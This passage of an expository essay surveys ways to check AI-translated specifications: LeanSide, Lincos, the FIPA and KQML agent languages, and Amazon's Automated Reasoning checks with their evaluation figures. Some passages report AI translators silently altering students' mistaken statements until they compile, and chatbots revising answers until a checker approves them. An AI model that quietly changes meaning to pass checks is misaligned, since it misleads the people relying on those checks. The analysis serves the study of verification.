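Everyone used the raw text first, so some of the improvement could come from seeing the same policies twice. Vatsa and colleagues estimate this effect from the second line of the table, where the improvement was not statistically significant and half of the people who had been wrong corrected themselves. If practice alone had the same effect on the hardest question, accuracy would have risen from 39% to about 70%, well short of the 93% reached with the tool. The tool therefore seems to help a great deal, though the study covers only two scenarios. On the hardest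 question, the tool's output also already showed that nothing had changed, so participants mostly had to read it. The raw-text figure may matter more, since most of these technically trained people saw differences that did not exist.

Asking a chatbot to explain the policy was not a reliable alternative, at least with the models Vatsa and colleagues tested. The models wrote fluent and consistent explanations, but when the researchers gave them a policy and 20 requests, half of which the policy allowed, even the best model predicted only 68% of the outcomes correctly. PolicySummarizer uses a language model only to shorten a result that ordinary software has computed. The software can then compare the shorter version with the original.

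### Restricted English with a checked translation

*Trustworthy Formal Natural Language Specifications* (Gordon and Matskevich, 2023) presents a prototype, running inside Lean, that lets people write a specification in English and inspect how it is translated. For example, a user can write `pspec [| addone is monotone |]`, and `pspec` produces a formal statement that the function `addone` never gives a smaller result for a larger input.

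The translation relies on a dictionary that gives each word a grammatical role and a meaning. For the sentence "four is even", the entries are:

- "four" is a noun phrase, and its meaning is the number 4.
- "even" is an adjective, and its meaning is the property of being even.
- "is" needs an adjective on its right and a noun phrase on its left to make a sentence, and its meaning is to apply the property to the thing.

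In categorial grammar, linguists write the role of "is" as (NP\S)/ADJ. The program first joins "is" to "even", giving a phrase that still needs a noun phrase on its left. Adding "four" completes the sentence, with the meaning `even 4`. "Even is four" has no translation under these entries, because "four" is not an adjective. Parsing a sentence resembles checking a proof in Lean, where each step must also have the right type.

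The program produces a certificate that shows how it interpreted each word and how it combined them. Gordon and Matskevich contrast this with translation by a language model, which leaves no such record and gives users no precise way to correct how it interprets a single word. With a modest dictionary, their prototype could correctly translate all the English descriptions they tried from a popular textbook, after minor changes to the wording.

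This makes the translation checkable, but the reader still depends on the dictionary. If its entry for "sorts" requires only an ordered output, "badSort sorts every list" counts as true. A suspicious reader could use the certificate to find the faulty entry, but someone who reads only the English sentence has little reason to be suspicious. Somebody also has to write an entry for every new word, which is a burden in software because each project invents its own terms.

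### LeanSide: students who never see the Lean code

*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks proofs written in free prose by undergraduates who don't know Lean. A language model divides the student's proof into small steps and translates each into a Lean statement, which an AI prover then tries to prove. Another component translates the statements back into ordinary mathematical language, and the student compares the result with the original. This component sees the Lean code and any error messages but not the student's proof, so it can't mask a mistranslation by repeating the student's words. A customer could check an AI-written software specification in the same way, by comparing a back-translation with their request.

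Guo and colleagues tried LeanSide in a linear algebra course at Berkeley and analysed 23 two-hour sessions, in which students submitted 137 proofs. According to expert reviewers, the system changed the meaning of 18 of the 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of the 117 incorrect ones (19%). In 12 of these 40 cases, the translator had silently repaired a small mistake. For example, a student might forget to transpose a matrix and so multiply two matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean rejects such expressions as badly formed, and the translator revised them until they compiled. Bastounis and colleagues' chatbot similarly replaced a wrong factorization with the right one.

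The students were fairly good at noticing when a translation had changed their meaning. Their judgement agreed with the experts' on 87% of the faithful translations and 83% of the unfaithful ones. In 11 rounds of revision, a student found a mistake of their own because the back-translation differed from what they had written. Students were most likely to miss a bad translation when the system had marked the step green, because they looked first at the steps with error messages.

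These rates may be too optimistic for ordinary use. After each round, the researchers asked the students whether every back-translation represented what they had meant, and few people working alone would check so thoroughly. The students were also checking their own arguments, a few lines at a time, in a subject they were studying. A manager reading the specification of a payment system may have only a vague idea of what it should contain.

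The check gave the students confidence once they had compared the translations. When they doubted a proof, being told that the whole proof was verified did little by itself to reassure them. They became confident as they confirmed that each step matched their intention. Lean's error messages were harder to use. Only 63% of those about single steps identified the mistake as a human helper would, because Lean often flagged details far below the level at which the students were thinking.

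At the end, the researchers showed the students the Lean code for one of their steps and explained the basic syntax. Twenty of the 23 were glad the code existed but learned nothing more from it. The other three learned something from the comments in the code. One of them found that a step marked as verified was true only because both sides equaled 0, not for the reason the student had in mind.

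## Two earlier formal languages for messages: Lincos and the agent languages of the 1990s

The students who used LeanSide could compare a translation with what they had meant because the system wrote back in ordinary mathematical English. In the 1950s the mathematician Hans Freudenthal designed a language for readers who shared no language with him. Lincos, short for *lingua cosmica*, was meant for radio messages to intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe, and he published it as a book in 1960. Three decades later, computer scientists began to design formal languages in which programs from different makers could report facts to one another and ask for things. Messages in both projects followed exact rules of form, but the designers also had to consider how a recipient finds out what the symbols refer to and whether the sender believes the message. These questions hardly trouble a mathematician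 who uses Lean.

### Teaching a language by radio

Shells and Pebbles' *A Genealogy of Freudenthal’s Lincos, Part II* (2026) points out that Freudenthal assumed his recipients would already know mathematics, so he had to teach them the language in which people on Earth express it. Schoolteachers are in the opposite position, since they can assume that children speak the language of the lesson but don't yet know the mathematics.

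He could not point at anything, so he began with numbers, which he could send as dots. In *Towards a Cosmic Language* (Freudenthal, 1980), he shows how easily even this can go wrong. Suppose the first two messages are these, where POF and RIK stand for unknown signals:

```
• • • •   POF   • •   RIK   • • • • • •
• •       POF   •     RIK   • • •
```

These messages have at least two readings. In the more obvious one, POF means "plus" and RIK means "equals". In the other, POF means "equals" and RIK means "subtracted from", so the first message states that 4 equals 2 subtracted from 6. More sums of the same kind would never show which reading is right, because a + b = c is true exactly when a = c − b is. Freudenthal therefore starts with sentences that have only one unknown word, such as "4 RIK 4", and introduces POF once the meaning of RIK is clear.

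Even then, RIK could mean "is at most", which fits "4 RIK 4" and every correct sum. The recipient has to prefer the simpler reading or wait for more evidence, which could come later in the programme, when Freudenthal stages conversations between actors with names like Ha and Hi. Ha asks for the X such that X = 2 + 2, Hi answers, and Ha responds with a word for "right" or "wrong". If Hi answered 3 and Ha rejected it, that would rule out "is at most", because 3 is at most 4. But the recipient would have to work out the words for "right" and "wrong" from the same conversations.

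Most Lincos words are arbitrary, but four dots are themselves an example of four. Freudenthal treats time in the same way. A message consists of a word for "duration", a long dash, the word for "equals", a word for "second" and a number. He repeats it with dashes of other lengths and on other wavelengths so that the recipient can notice that the number is always proportional to the length of the dash.

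Once the recipient knows the second, Freudenthal can use physics to convey other units. He states the speed of light in human units, so a recipient who has measured it can work out the human unit of length. A formula for the wavelengths that hydrogen emits makes the result more precise. He conveys the unit of mass with Newton's law of gravitation.

Words for human behaviour were the hardest to teach, since the recipient can learn them only from the actors' conversations. To teach "know", Freudenthal has Ha ask for 2 + 2, Hi answer 4, and Ha remark that Hi knows. Freudenthal admits that this is not enough and adds less direct examples, such as Ha remarking that Hi knows what Ha has asked. He estimates that it takes several hundred pages to teach about 200 words, not counting those of mathematics and logic.

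### A message that contains its own logic

Alexander Ollongren of Leiden University later rebuilt Lincos on the logic of Coq (now Rocq). *Large-Size Message Construction for ETI* (Ollongren and Vakoch, 2004) starts from a plan to send extraterrestrials long texts in a human language, with notes in the new Lincos that set out the logic of each text. Because the recipients might not understand the notes either, Ollongren and Vakoch want Lincos to allow *self-interpretation*, meaning that a message contains what a recipient needs to work out the logic of Lincos.

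One of their examples is the rule that from "A and B" one may infer A. In Lean's notation, their treatment of it looks like this:

```lean
axiom Elim_and : ∀ X Y P : Prop, (X → Y → P) → (X ∧ Y) → P

theorem take_left (A B : Prop) (a : A ∧ B) : A :=
  Elim_and A B A (fun h1 h2 => h1) a
```

The first line assumes that a claim P follows from "X and Y" if some function derives P from a proof of X and a proof of Y. The theorem uses this assumption with A for P. The function `fun h1 h2 => h1` takes a proof of A and a proof of B and returns the first, so its type is `A → B → A`. `Elim_and` turns it into a function from proofs of "A and B" to proofs of A, and applying that function to `a` gives a proof of A. If the function returned `h2` instead, the same construction would give a proof of B.

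Lincos explains the rule with an expression in the language itself, which the recipient can calculate with, whereas a human textbook might use a truth table or an example about the weather. Ollongren and Vakoch hope that a recipient who sees enough expressions will pick up the rules for building them. *On the Unversality of Lingua Cosmica Logica* (Ollongren, 2013) describes a later version of Lincos that can express all of Aristotle's syllogisms, such as the step from "all humans are mortal" and "all Greeks are human" to "all Greeks are mortal".

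### An assumption that proves everything

The 2004 paper contains a mistake that shows the limits of such an explanation. Besides the rule for taking "A and B" apart, logic needs a rule for putting it together: given A, and given B, infer "A and B". Ollongren and Vakoch say that their system cannot derive this rule, so they add it as a hypothesis called `Intro_and`. In Lean's notation, the first line below is the hypothesis as they printed it, and the second is the one they needed:

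```lean
axiom Intro_and_printed : ∀ X Y : Prop, X ∧ Y
axiom Intro_and_correct : ∀ X Y : Prop, X → Y → X ∧ Y
```

The correct version requires a proof of X and a proof of Y before it yields "X and Y". The printed version requires neither proof, so under it any two propositions are both true.

Anything at all now follows in two steps. Take any proposition Q, and put it in the place of both X and Y to get "Q and Q". Then infer Q with the rule for taking "and" apart:

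```lean
theorem anything (Q : Prop) : Q :=
  take_left Q Q (Intro_and_printed Q Q)
```

Q could be "3 = 7", or it could be "3 ≠ 7", so a recipient who accepted the hypothesis could prove both.

The two conditions were missing before the paper was scanned, although the digital copy does garble some symbols, including the second Y in this hypothesis. The line that uses the hypothesis applies it only to the propositions A and B and concludes "A and B", although nothing in the example assumes a proof of either. In their rules for "or", Ollongren and Vakoch do assume such proofs and pass them on. Their prose also gives the rule for "and" correctly, so only the formal text is wrong. Readers of OpenAI's papers had to look for the same kind of mismatch.

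Coq would not have caught the mistake. Like Lean, it accepts any well-formed axiom without proof, and "for all X and Y, X and Y" is well formed. The line that uses the hypothesis also has the right type. In Lean, `#print axioms` would list `Intro_and_printed`, but a person would still have to notice that it is far too strong. Lean and Rocq avoid this risk because their definition of "and" supplies the correct rule, so nobody has to postulate it.

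Human readers can check the formula against the sentence next to it or any logic textbook, but an extraterrestrial relying on self-interpretation would have only the message itself. A careful one would probably derive a contradiction and guess that the sender had made a mistake, but could not be sure which line was wrong.

### What logic leaves open

Correcting `Intro_and` would repair the logic, but the recipient would still not know what A and B are about. Philosophers and AI researchers call the link between symbols and the things they refer to *grounding*. Logic specifies how symbols relate to one another but does not supply this link.

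Suppose a message contains two unknown words, P and G, and one rule: if P(x, y) and P(y, z), then G(x, z). One recipient takes P to mean "is a parent of" and G to mean "is a grandparent of". Another takes them to mean "is the day before" and "is two days before". The rule is true on both readings, and so is every theorem that follows from it. The two recipients could therefore check each other's proofs without discovering that they understood the words differently. Adding rules would exclude some readings, but any reading with the same structure as the intended one would still satisfy them all.

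Freudenthal avoided this when he could send an example of the thing itself, such as a number of dots or a dash that lasts three seconds, or when both sender and recipient could measure something, such as the speed of light. Ollongren and Vakoch accept that humans and extraterrestrials have no obvious stock of shared examples, so they take their examples from logic. A recipient may be able to learn the meaning of "and" from such a message, but not the meaning of "rain".

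Shells and Pebbles traces Freudenthal's choice of starting points to his mentor, the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who derived the natural numbers from the experience of one moment following another. It quotes Brouwer, who wrote in 1905, "Only an understanding that already exists, can be accompanied by language." Lean's users have that understanding. Scholze's collaborators, for example, already knew what the answers should be when they tested the definition of Ext on small examples.

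### Defining messages by the sender's beliefs

Grounding is easier for programs that exchange messages on Earth, because their designers can agree on a vocabulary beforehand. In the 1990s, researchers wanted *agents*, programs that act on behalf of different users and companies, to deal with one another without a person in between. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2011) describes KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, as the first practical attempt at this. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a non-profit association in Geneva, developed a closely related language, FIPA-ACL, and issued it as a standard in 2002.

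Both languages draw on the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle, who treated speaking as a kind of action. "The door is open" informs someone, and "open the door" asks for something. People usually leave the kind of action for the listener to work out, but an agent language puts it in the first word of the message. An example in the standard, FIPA (2002), amounts to this:

```
(inform
  :sender i
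  :receiver j
  :content "weather(today, raining)"
  :language Prolog)
```

The message type is `inform`, and the content is a statement in the programming language Prolog. A message can also name an *ontology*, the agreed vocabulary that gives words like `raining` their meaning.

The standard then defines what it is to inform someone. For a sender i, a receiver j and a proposition φ, the definition is:

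```
⟨i, inform(j, φ)⟩
  FP:  Bᵢ φ  ∧  ¬Bᵢ (Bifⱼ φ ∨ Uifⱼ φ)
  RE:  Bⱼ φ
```

FP stands for "feasibility preconditions", which must hold before the agent may send the message. RE stands for "rational effect", the result an agent would send it to achieve.

| Part | Meaning | Where φ is "it is raining" |
|---|---|---|
| Bᵢ φ | The sender believes φ | i believes that it is raining |
| Bifⱼ φ | The receiver believes φ or believes that φ is false | j has made up its mind about the rain |
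| Uifⱼ φ | The receiver is unsure but thinks either φ or its opposite more likely | j leans one way or the other |
| ¬Bᵢ (Bifⱼ φ ∨ Uifⱼ φ) | The sender does not already think that the receiver has a view on φ | As far as i is aware, j has no view on the rain |
| Bⱼ φ | The receiver comes to believe φ | j believes that it is raining |

The first condition requires the sender to be sincere. The condition about the receiver distinguishes `inform` from two other message types. If i thinks that j already leans towards rain, it should send `confirm`, and if i thinks that j wrongly believes the weather is dry, it should send `disconfirm`. Taken literally, the condition about the receiver would stop an agent from using `inform` to read an order back to a customer who has just placed it, since the customer already knows what the order was.

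KQML's corresponding message type, `tell`, is meant to achieve less. Vieira and colleagues present conditions in the style that Yannis Labrou and Tim Finin proposed for it in 1994. The sender must believe the statement and know that the receiver wants to know whether the sender believes it. Afterwards, the receiver knows that the sender believes the statement, but need not believe it too.

FIPA does not guarantee a message's effect either. According to the standard, whether j comes to believe that it is raining depends on j's trust in i's sincerity and reliability. But j may conclude that i believes it, because one of the standard's formal properties allows anyone who observes a message to infer that its lasting preconditions hold. In a footnote, the standard acknowledges that an agent might not want to be sincere, for example to protect confidential information, and places such cases outside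 its scope. That may be harmless among cooperating programs in one company, but a receiver dealing with a stranger's program would be assuming the sender's sincerity when it needed to check it.

### Wooldridge's verification problem

The standard requires every agent that uses `inform` to follow this definition. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (Wooldridge, 1998) examines whether an independent observer could determine that an agent does so. A follow-up, *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (Wooldridge, 1999), separates testing whether an agent's messages have the right form, which Wooldridge calls trivial, from testing whether the agent respects the meaning of each message whenever it sends one. For `inform`, the second test requires the observer to establish what the agent believes, and nobody had a general method for finding beliefs in FIPA's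 sense in a program.

One weather program might report what its rain gauge shows, while another, belonging to an umbrella seller, reports rain every day whatever its gauge shows. During a wet week the two send identical messages, so an observer who sees only the messages can't tell which program is following the standard. On the first dry day the seller's program will send a false report, but that doesn't prove insincerity, because an honest program with a broken gauge could send the same report.

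Reading the program's code may not help. FIPA deliberately leaves the design of agents open, so an agent's goals and intentions may be labelled data or may be only implicit in how a simple Java program runs. An inspector therefore has no agreed place to look for them. Vieira and colleagues give the example of old software wrapped in an agent so that it can communicate. There is no definition of when the old software believes something, so no one can prove that its messages are sincere.

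Wooldridge proposes to replace belief with a notion of knowledge that applies to any program. A program knows φ if φ is true in every possible state of the whole system in which the program's own state is the same as it is now. Suppose a rain gauge sets a program's variable `wet` to 1. If `wet` can be 1 only when it is raining, the program knows that it is raining. If a garden sprinkler can also set off the gauge, `wet` can be 1 when there is no rain, so the program doesn't know that it is raining, even when it is.

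Under this definition, one can prove that a program sends `inform` only when it knows the content, just as one proves other claims about software. The proof requires the program's code and a correct model of its surroundings, including the sprinklers. The definition also sets a high standard, since a program whose instruments can fail in ways it cannot detect will know very little. Wooldridge offers the language as a proof of concept, not as a serious rival to FIPA's.

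Vieira and colleagues instead define messages for agents written in AgentSpeak, a programming language in which each agent keeps its beliefs in an explicit list. "The agent believes φ" then has an exact meaning, and an inspector with access to the agent can compare its messages with its list. They acknowledge that the definition covers only AgentSpeak agents. It also doesn't cover dishonesty by a person who edits the list. If the umbrella seller adds "it is raining" to the agent's list by hand, the agent believes it in the defined sense, and its report counts as sincere.

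Both remedies work by inspecting the sender's internal state, because an outside observer can check the form of an `inform` message but not its sincerity. This is harder with today's language models, which have no labelled list of beliefs to consult. It is just as hard to tell whether the reasons a model states are the ones that led to its answer.

An `inform` message contains a claim but no evidence, unlike a theorem that comes with its proof. The message's formal definition specifies what the sender should believe, but gives the receiver no way to check whether the sender does.

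### Defining messages by public commitments

Munindar Singh of North Carolina State University went further in 1998. He argued that if no one can reliably determine the beliefs and intentions of agents built by different people, the meaning of a message should not depend on them. He proposed defining messages by the commitments they create between agents, since others can observe these. A later version states the commitments in temporal logic, a formal language for claims about what happens before, after or until something else.

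Promises show the difference best. In one FIPA example, an agent sends an `agree` message about delivering a box to a certain place. By definition, sending this message is the same as informing the other agent that the sender intends to deliver the box. If the sender later comes to believe that delivery is impossible, it may drop the intention and still comply with the standard, because the message was true when sent.

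On Singh's approach, `agree` would oblige the sender to deliver the box, whatever its state of mind when it agreed and even if it later changed its mind. Anyone with the record of messages and deliveries can check whether it kept the promise. Freudenthal had planned to teach extraterrestrials the word "promise" in much the same way. In his example, two actors promise each other to do something, and a third, who has only heard them, states that they are now obliged to do it.

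How much an observer can check depends on the wording of the commitment:

- "I will deliver the box by Friday." On Saturday, the record settles whether the sender kept the promise.
- "I will deliver the box eventually." The record can show that the sender has kept this promise, but never that the sender has broken it, because the delivery could still come tomorrow.
- "I will never pass on your address." A leak proves that the sender has broken this promise, but no record can prove that the sender will go on keeping it, and a leak that nobody observes goes unpunished.

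An agent that wants its promises to count therefore has to give deadlines and confine itself to actions that leave a trace.

The approach has other drawbacks. The agents, or the people who run them, must agree beforehand on what each type of message commits the sender to. Someone has to record the commitments and penalize agents that break them, and an agent that can return under a new name can largely avoid the penalties. The approach also suits statements of fact less well than promises. A market could require the umbrella seller's program to pay compensation if it says "it is raining" on a dry day. But someone would then have to check the weather, and a program that reported rain because its gauge was broken would owe as much as one that lied.

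Most importantly, defining messages by commitments leaves unanswered the question that FIPA's definition raised, whether the sender intends to do what it says. An agent that doesn't intend to deliver the box makes the same commitment as one that does. The receiver can't tell them apart until Friday has passed, unless the sender must prove in advance that its actions will keep the promise.

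## Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks: testing a chatbot's answers against written rules

When an airline's chatbot tells a customer that a refund is due, the airline can check that answer against its written refund rules without knowing whether the chatbot believes it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that tries to do this automatically. It translates a company's rules and each question and answer into the same logic, then uses an SMT solver to test whether the answer follows from the rules. The chatbot doesn't have to supply a proof, because the solver looks for one.

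AWS began previewing the service in December 2024 and made it generally available in August 2025. The launch notice, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), advertises "provable assurance in detecting AI hallucinations", which are plausible but false statements by a language model.

### From a policy document to rules

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how the system works, under the name ARc. Nearly all of the researchers work at AWS, and the first version of the paper appeared in November 2025.

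A language model reads the policy document in pieces. For each piece, it declares variables and writes rules that connect them. Every variable has a type (true or false, a number, or one option from a list) and a description in English. Software then merges variables from different pieces if they appear to mean the same thing.

Suppose an airline offers a refund if a flight leaves at least five hours late, and none for a shorter delay. The model might turn the first part into the rule `(=> (>= delayHours 5) refundDue)`. In SMT-LIB, the solver's language, each operator comes before the things it applies to, so this means "if `delayHours` is at least 5, then `refundDue` is true".

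Someone at the airline should then review the rules. This one would also give a refund to passengers who took the late flight and reached their destination. Ryanair's actual refund policy leaves the same point unclear, as An and colleagues noticed when they formalized it. If the airline wants to refund only the passengers who stayed behind, the reviewer has to add a variable and correct the rules:

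```
delayHours  Real  Hours between scheduled and actual departure
travelled   Bool  Whether the passenger took the flight
refundDue   Bool  Whether the airline owes the passenger a refund

Rule 1: (=> (and (>= delayHours 5) (not travelled)) refundDue)
Rule 2: (=> (< delayHours 5) (not refundDue))
Rule 3: (=> travelled (not refundDue))
```

Reviewers don't have to read SMT-LIB, because the service also shows the rules in English. It builds this English from fixed templates, so a language model can't introduce mistakes into it. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a report links each rule to the sentences it came from. The solver can also generate scenarios that the rules allow. Under the first version of the rule, one such scenario could be a passenger who took a flight seven hours late and is due a refund, and a reviewer who objects to this outcome has found the rule's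 fault.

### Three answers about a refund

Once the rules are ready, several language models (three in An and colleagues' main tests) independently translate each question and answer into premises, which are the facts of the case, and a claim. Suppose the chatbot answers "Yes, you can have a refund" to three customers, so that the claim is always that `refundDue` is true:

| Customer's message | Premises | Verdict |
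|---|---|---|
| "My flight left six hours late, so I went home. Can I have a refund?" | `delayHours` = 6, `travelled` = false | VALID |
| "My flight left two hours late, so I went home. Can I have a refund?" | `delayHours` = 2, `travelled` = false | INVALID |
| "My flight left six hours late and ruined my holiday. Can I have a refund?" | `delayHours` = 6, but the models disagree about `travelled` | TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS |

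The solver checks that the premises are compatible with the rules, because contradictory premises and rules would prove any claim. It also looks for a situation in which the rules and premises hold but the claim is false. For the first customer, rule 1 makes `refundDue` true, so no such situation exists, which proves the claim. For the second, rule 2 makes `refundDue` false, so the claim can't be true. The service returns rule 2 with its verdict, and the chatbot can use the rule to correct its answer.

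It's unclear from the third message whether the customer took the flight. Suppose two models produce translations in which the customer did, and one produces a translation in which the customer didn't. The solver gives each translation a confidence score equal to the share of the three translations that support it, here 2/3 and 1/3. It compares meanings, so `(>= delayHours 5)` and `(not (< delayHours 5))` would count as agreement. By default all three must agree, so the service reports both readings and gives no verdict on the claim. The airline's software can then ask the customer which reading is right.

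If all three models had left `travelled` out, the verdict would have been SATISFIABLE, meaning that the answer could be right or wrong. The service would then describe one situation in which it is right and one in which it is wrong. An and colleagues give an example in which this exposes an easily missed error. A senior with $35.40 wants to visit a park, and a chatbot answers that this isn't enough. With the 40% senior discount, admission costs $35.75 including fees and tax, and two Claude models from 2025 agreed with the chatbot. But the solver found that the visitor can buy $15 of park credit for $9. Using the credit cuts the discount to 25%, but the total still falls to $35.34.

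### What the 99% measures

An and colleagues tested ARc on 563 pairs of questions and answers about 59 documents. Nobody corrected the extracted rules before the test. The answer was correct in 377 pairs. They made most of the other 186 by altering correct answers, for example by removing a necessary condition or reversing the conclusion. They ran every pair three times, which gave 1,689 decisions.

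| Method | Correct answers confirmed | "Valid" verdicts that were wrong | "Soundness" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, all three translations must agree | 169 of 1,131 (14.9%) | 10 of 179 (5.6%) | 99.4% |
| ARc, one translation | 317 of 1,131 (28.0%) | 27 of 344 (7.8%) | 98.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 622 of 1,131 (55.0%) | 49 of 671 (7.3%) | 97.1% |
| LINC, an earlier system that uses a theorem prover | 75 of 1,131 (6.6%) | 1 of 76 (1.3%) | 99.9% |

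"Soundness" in this table is the share of all decisions in which the checker did not approve a wrong answer. This is a much weaker standard than kernel soundness, which fails if the kernel accepts a single false statement. A checker that approved nothing would score 100%, and one that approved everything would still score 67% on this test, because two-thirds of the answers were correct.

About one in 18 VALID verdicts in the test was wrong, and someone who receives an answer marked VALID needs to know that rate. An and colleagues prefer to measure how often any given request leads to a wrong approval, because that is what their customers, who run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day, want to know. In 10,000 answers like those in the test, ARc would wrongly approve about 59, correctly approve about 1,000 and leave about 5,700 correct answers unconfirmed.

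They accept this trade-off because a wrongly approved answer reaches the customer, while an unconfirmed answer can go back to the chatbot for revision or to a human agent. That seems reasonable for a bank or an airline with enough agents. The launch notice's claim of "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" is harder to defend, because ARc detected 14.9% of the correct responses in this test. Its accuracy in the usual sense, the share of decisions that were right, was 42.4%.

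ARc also compares less well with Claude Sonnet 4.5 than the soundness scores suggest. Claude confirmed more than three times as many correct answers as ARc, and the difference between 5.6% and 7.3% wrong verdicts could be due to chance. ARc's clearer advantage is that it shows which rules and premises led to each verdict, so a person can find the mistake when a verdict is wrong.

An and colleagues spent several hours correcting the rules extracted from Ryanair's refund policy, which improved ARc's results on a set of 62 test cases. Before the corrections, ARc confirmed 11 of 44 correct answers and wrongly approved 2 others. Afterwards, it confirmed 20 of the 44 and wrongly approved none. However, 20 approvals without a mistake are still compatible with an error rate above 10%, and the team had used some of the test cases while making the corrections.

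All these figures are Amazon's own, and the extended dataset isn't public. No one outside the company appears to have published a benchmark of the service. *The cure?* (2025), by tecRacer, a consultancy that works with AWS, describes a small trial using an invented company that insures people against mythical creatures. The policy covers at most 50 zombies. The service rated an answer that the policy would not cover 51 as VALID in one run and TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS in another. tecRacer says the data were identical, but the printed questions differ in one word ("hold" and "held").

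Another result from the trial suggests a fault in the extracted rules. The insurer forbids vampires and zombies in the same area and covers at most four vampires per household. An answer saying that a basic policy covers five vampires living with ten zombies looks wrong on both counts, but the check returned SATISFIABLE. The extracted rule that tecRacer prints forbids the creatures from living together but doesn't link this to coverage, which may explain the result.

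### Errors in the rules, the translation and the facts

If the rules are wrong, the solver can reach a wrong verdict even when it works correctly. Wrong rules are easiest to notice when they contradict each other. Ryanair's policy rules out refunds for passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but later lists exceptions, including passengers whom the airline refused to board. ARc extracted the general rule without its exceptions. In a test question about a passenger who was refused boarding, one rule required a refund and another ruled it out, so ARc returned the verdict IMPOSSIBLE with both rules attached.

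A missing condition triggers no such warning. In an example from AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy*, an employer grants parental leave to full-time staff after twelve months, but the extracted rule omits the twelve-month requirement. If a chatbot tells a full-time employee who started last week that they can take leave, the check returns VALID.

A careful reader could catch this, but may have a lot to read. When An and colleagues gave the system a 274-page document, it produced 1,467 rules, which would take about 24 hours to read at one a minute. Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, discusses ARc among other systems and argues that the human reviewer is the weakest link, because programmers who work with AI tend to accept every change it proposes. A compliance officer may be more careful than a hurried programmer, but the people who judged specifications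 for a simulated robot also approved too many.

Vague policies also make checking harder, even without a solver. *PolicyGuard* (2026) tests a similar system for compliance reviews. When a language model made the decisions, adding more explicit rules to the original policy text raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 84.4%.

Translating each conversation is a separate source of error. A model might record "2 years" of service as `tenureMonths` = 2 instead of 24. If three models make the same mistake, they will agree, and the solver will work from the wrong number. The verdict also covers only what the variables can express. AWS gives the example of a student who claims, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the verdict may be VALID. The service will probably list the fake note as untranslated text, but software that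 reads only the verdict would miss it.

Finally, the service takes the customer's facts as given. If a customer took the flight but claims to have gone home, the service will mark the chatbot's answer that a refund is due as VALID. That verdict is correct under the rules, but the airline will pay a refund it doesn't owe unless it checks its passenger list.

Revising answers until they pass makes errors more likely to get through. On policies from six businesses, An and colleagues found that three rounds of revision raised the share of answers marked VALID from 9% to 46%. Many of the revised answers were probably better, since the chatbot could add conditions it had left out. But each attempt is another chance for a bad translation. ARc wrongly approved 1.8% of the incorrect answers in the main test. If a chatbot made ten wrong attempts, each with an independent 1.8% chance of approval, at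 least one would pass about one time in six. In a small test that allowed up to ten revisions, ARc approved an answer to one of 14 questions that the documents could not answer. The other methods approved answers to between 9 and 14 of them.

### Formalizing the same requirement five times

ARc compares translations to check whether they are reliable. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) uses the same comparison to find unclear rules before anyone relies on them. Its system, VERIMED, audits requirements for medical devices. A language model formalizes each requirement five times, at a setting that makes its output vary, and a solver compares every pair of results.

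One example is a requirement that dialysate, the fluid that cleans the blood in a dialysis machine, stay between 33°C and 40°C. The model produced three readings: one excluded both endpoints, one included both, and one included only 40°C. The solver returned 33°C and 40°C as temperatures on which the readings disagreed, and the model used them to rewrite the requirement. This process repeated until all five versions agreed.

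VERIMED flagged 12 of 64 requirements for a dialysis machine, and after rewriting, the model interpreted each of the 12 in only one way. That interpretation could still be wrong, so an engineer has to decide whether exactly 40°C is acceptable. The check would also miss a misreading that the model makes every time. ARc reduces that risk by using different models, though they may make the same mistakes.

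Hall and Eiers also show that a formalization can go wrong even when the requirements are unambiguous. One requirement covers what happens when pressure in the vein falls below its lower limit. Another requires the pressure to stay at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit. VERIMED treats both as descriptions of what the machine always does, rather than what it must do. Under that reading the pressure can never be too low, so VERIMED flagged the first requirement as redundant. But a designer needs the first requirement for when the machine fails to meet the second. A checker using these rules would accept any answer to a question about low pressure, because that situation contradicts the rules, unless it also checked for contradictory premises, as ARc does.

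Hall and Eiers treat such flags as prompts for an engineer to look again. The solver is therefore useful even when the formalization is doubtful, because a strange result can lead the engineer to the sentence that caused it.

### When the verdict is right and the meaning is wrong

Some mistranslations produce no strange result. If rule 1 of the refund policy had `>` instead of `>=`, all three customers in the table would still get the same verdicts. Only a customer who didn't take a flight that left exactly five hours late would get a different verdict, SATISFIABLE instead of VALID. Tests with delays of two and six hours would not reveal the error.

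In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) collected 950 formalizations that language models wrote for 197 problems. Of these, 260 gave the expected verdict but were not equivalent to a reference formalization. The team compared methods of detecting such mismatches by how often each ranked a faithful formalization above an unfaithful one. Checking only the verdict scores 50%, the same as guessing, because both formalizations give the same verdict. Voting among five attempts scored 86%. Translating the formal text back into English scored 58% on a smaller set.

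The best method, a language model that the team had trained on examples labelled by a solver, scored 96%. But it had learned to recognize agreement with the reference, and the reference isn't always the most natural reading of the original sentence. For a set of disputed cases, a panel of language models judged what the original sentence meant. The trained model scored 68% against the panel's judgments, while an untrained model acting as judge scored 78%.

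*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) uses a solver, rather than a language model, for the final judgement on a language model's translation of an English sentence into logic. The system derives the sentence's possible meanings from a grammar that linguists wrote by hand and converts each meaning into logic. The solver then tests whether the model's translation is equivalent to one of them. "Every student read a book", for example, can mean that all the students read the same book or that they may have read different ones, and FOL-Proof accepts a translation that matches either meaning. If the grammar can't handle the sentence or the search is incomplete, the system gives no verdict.

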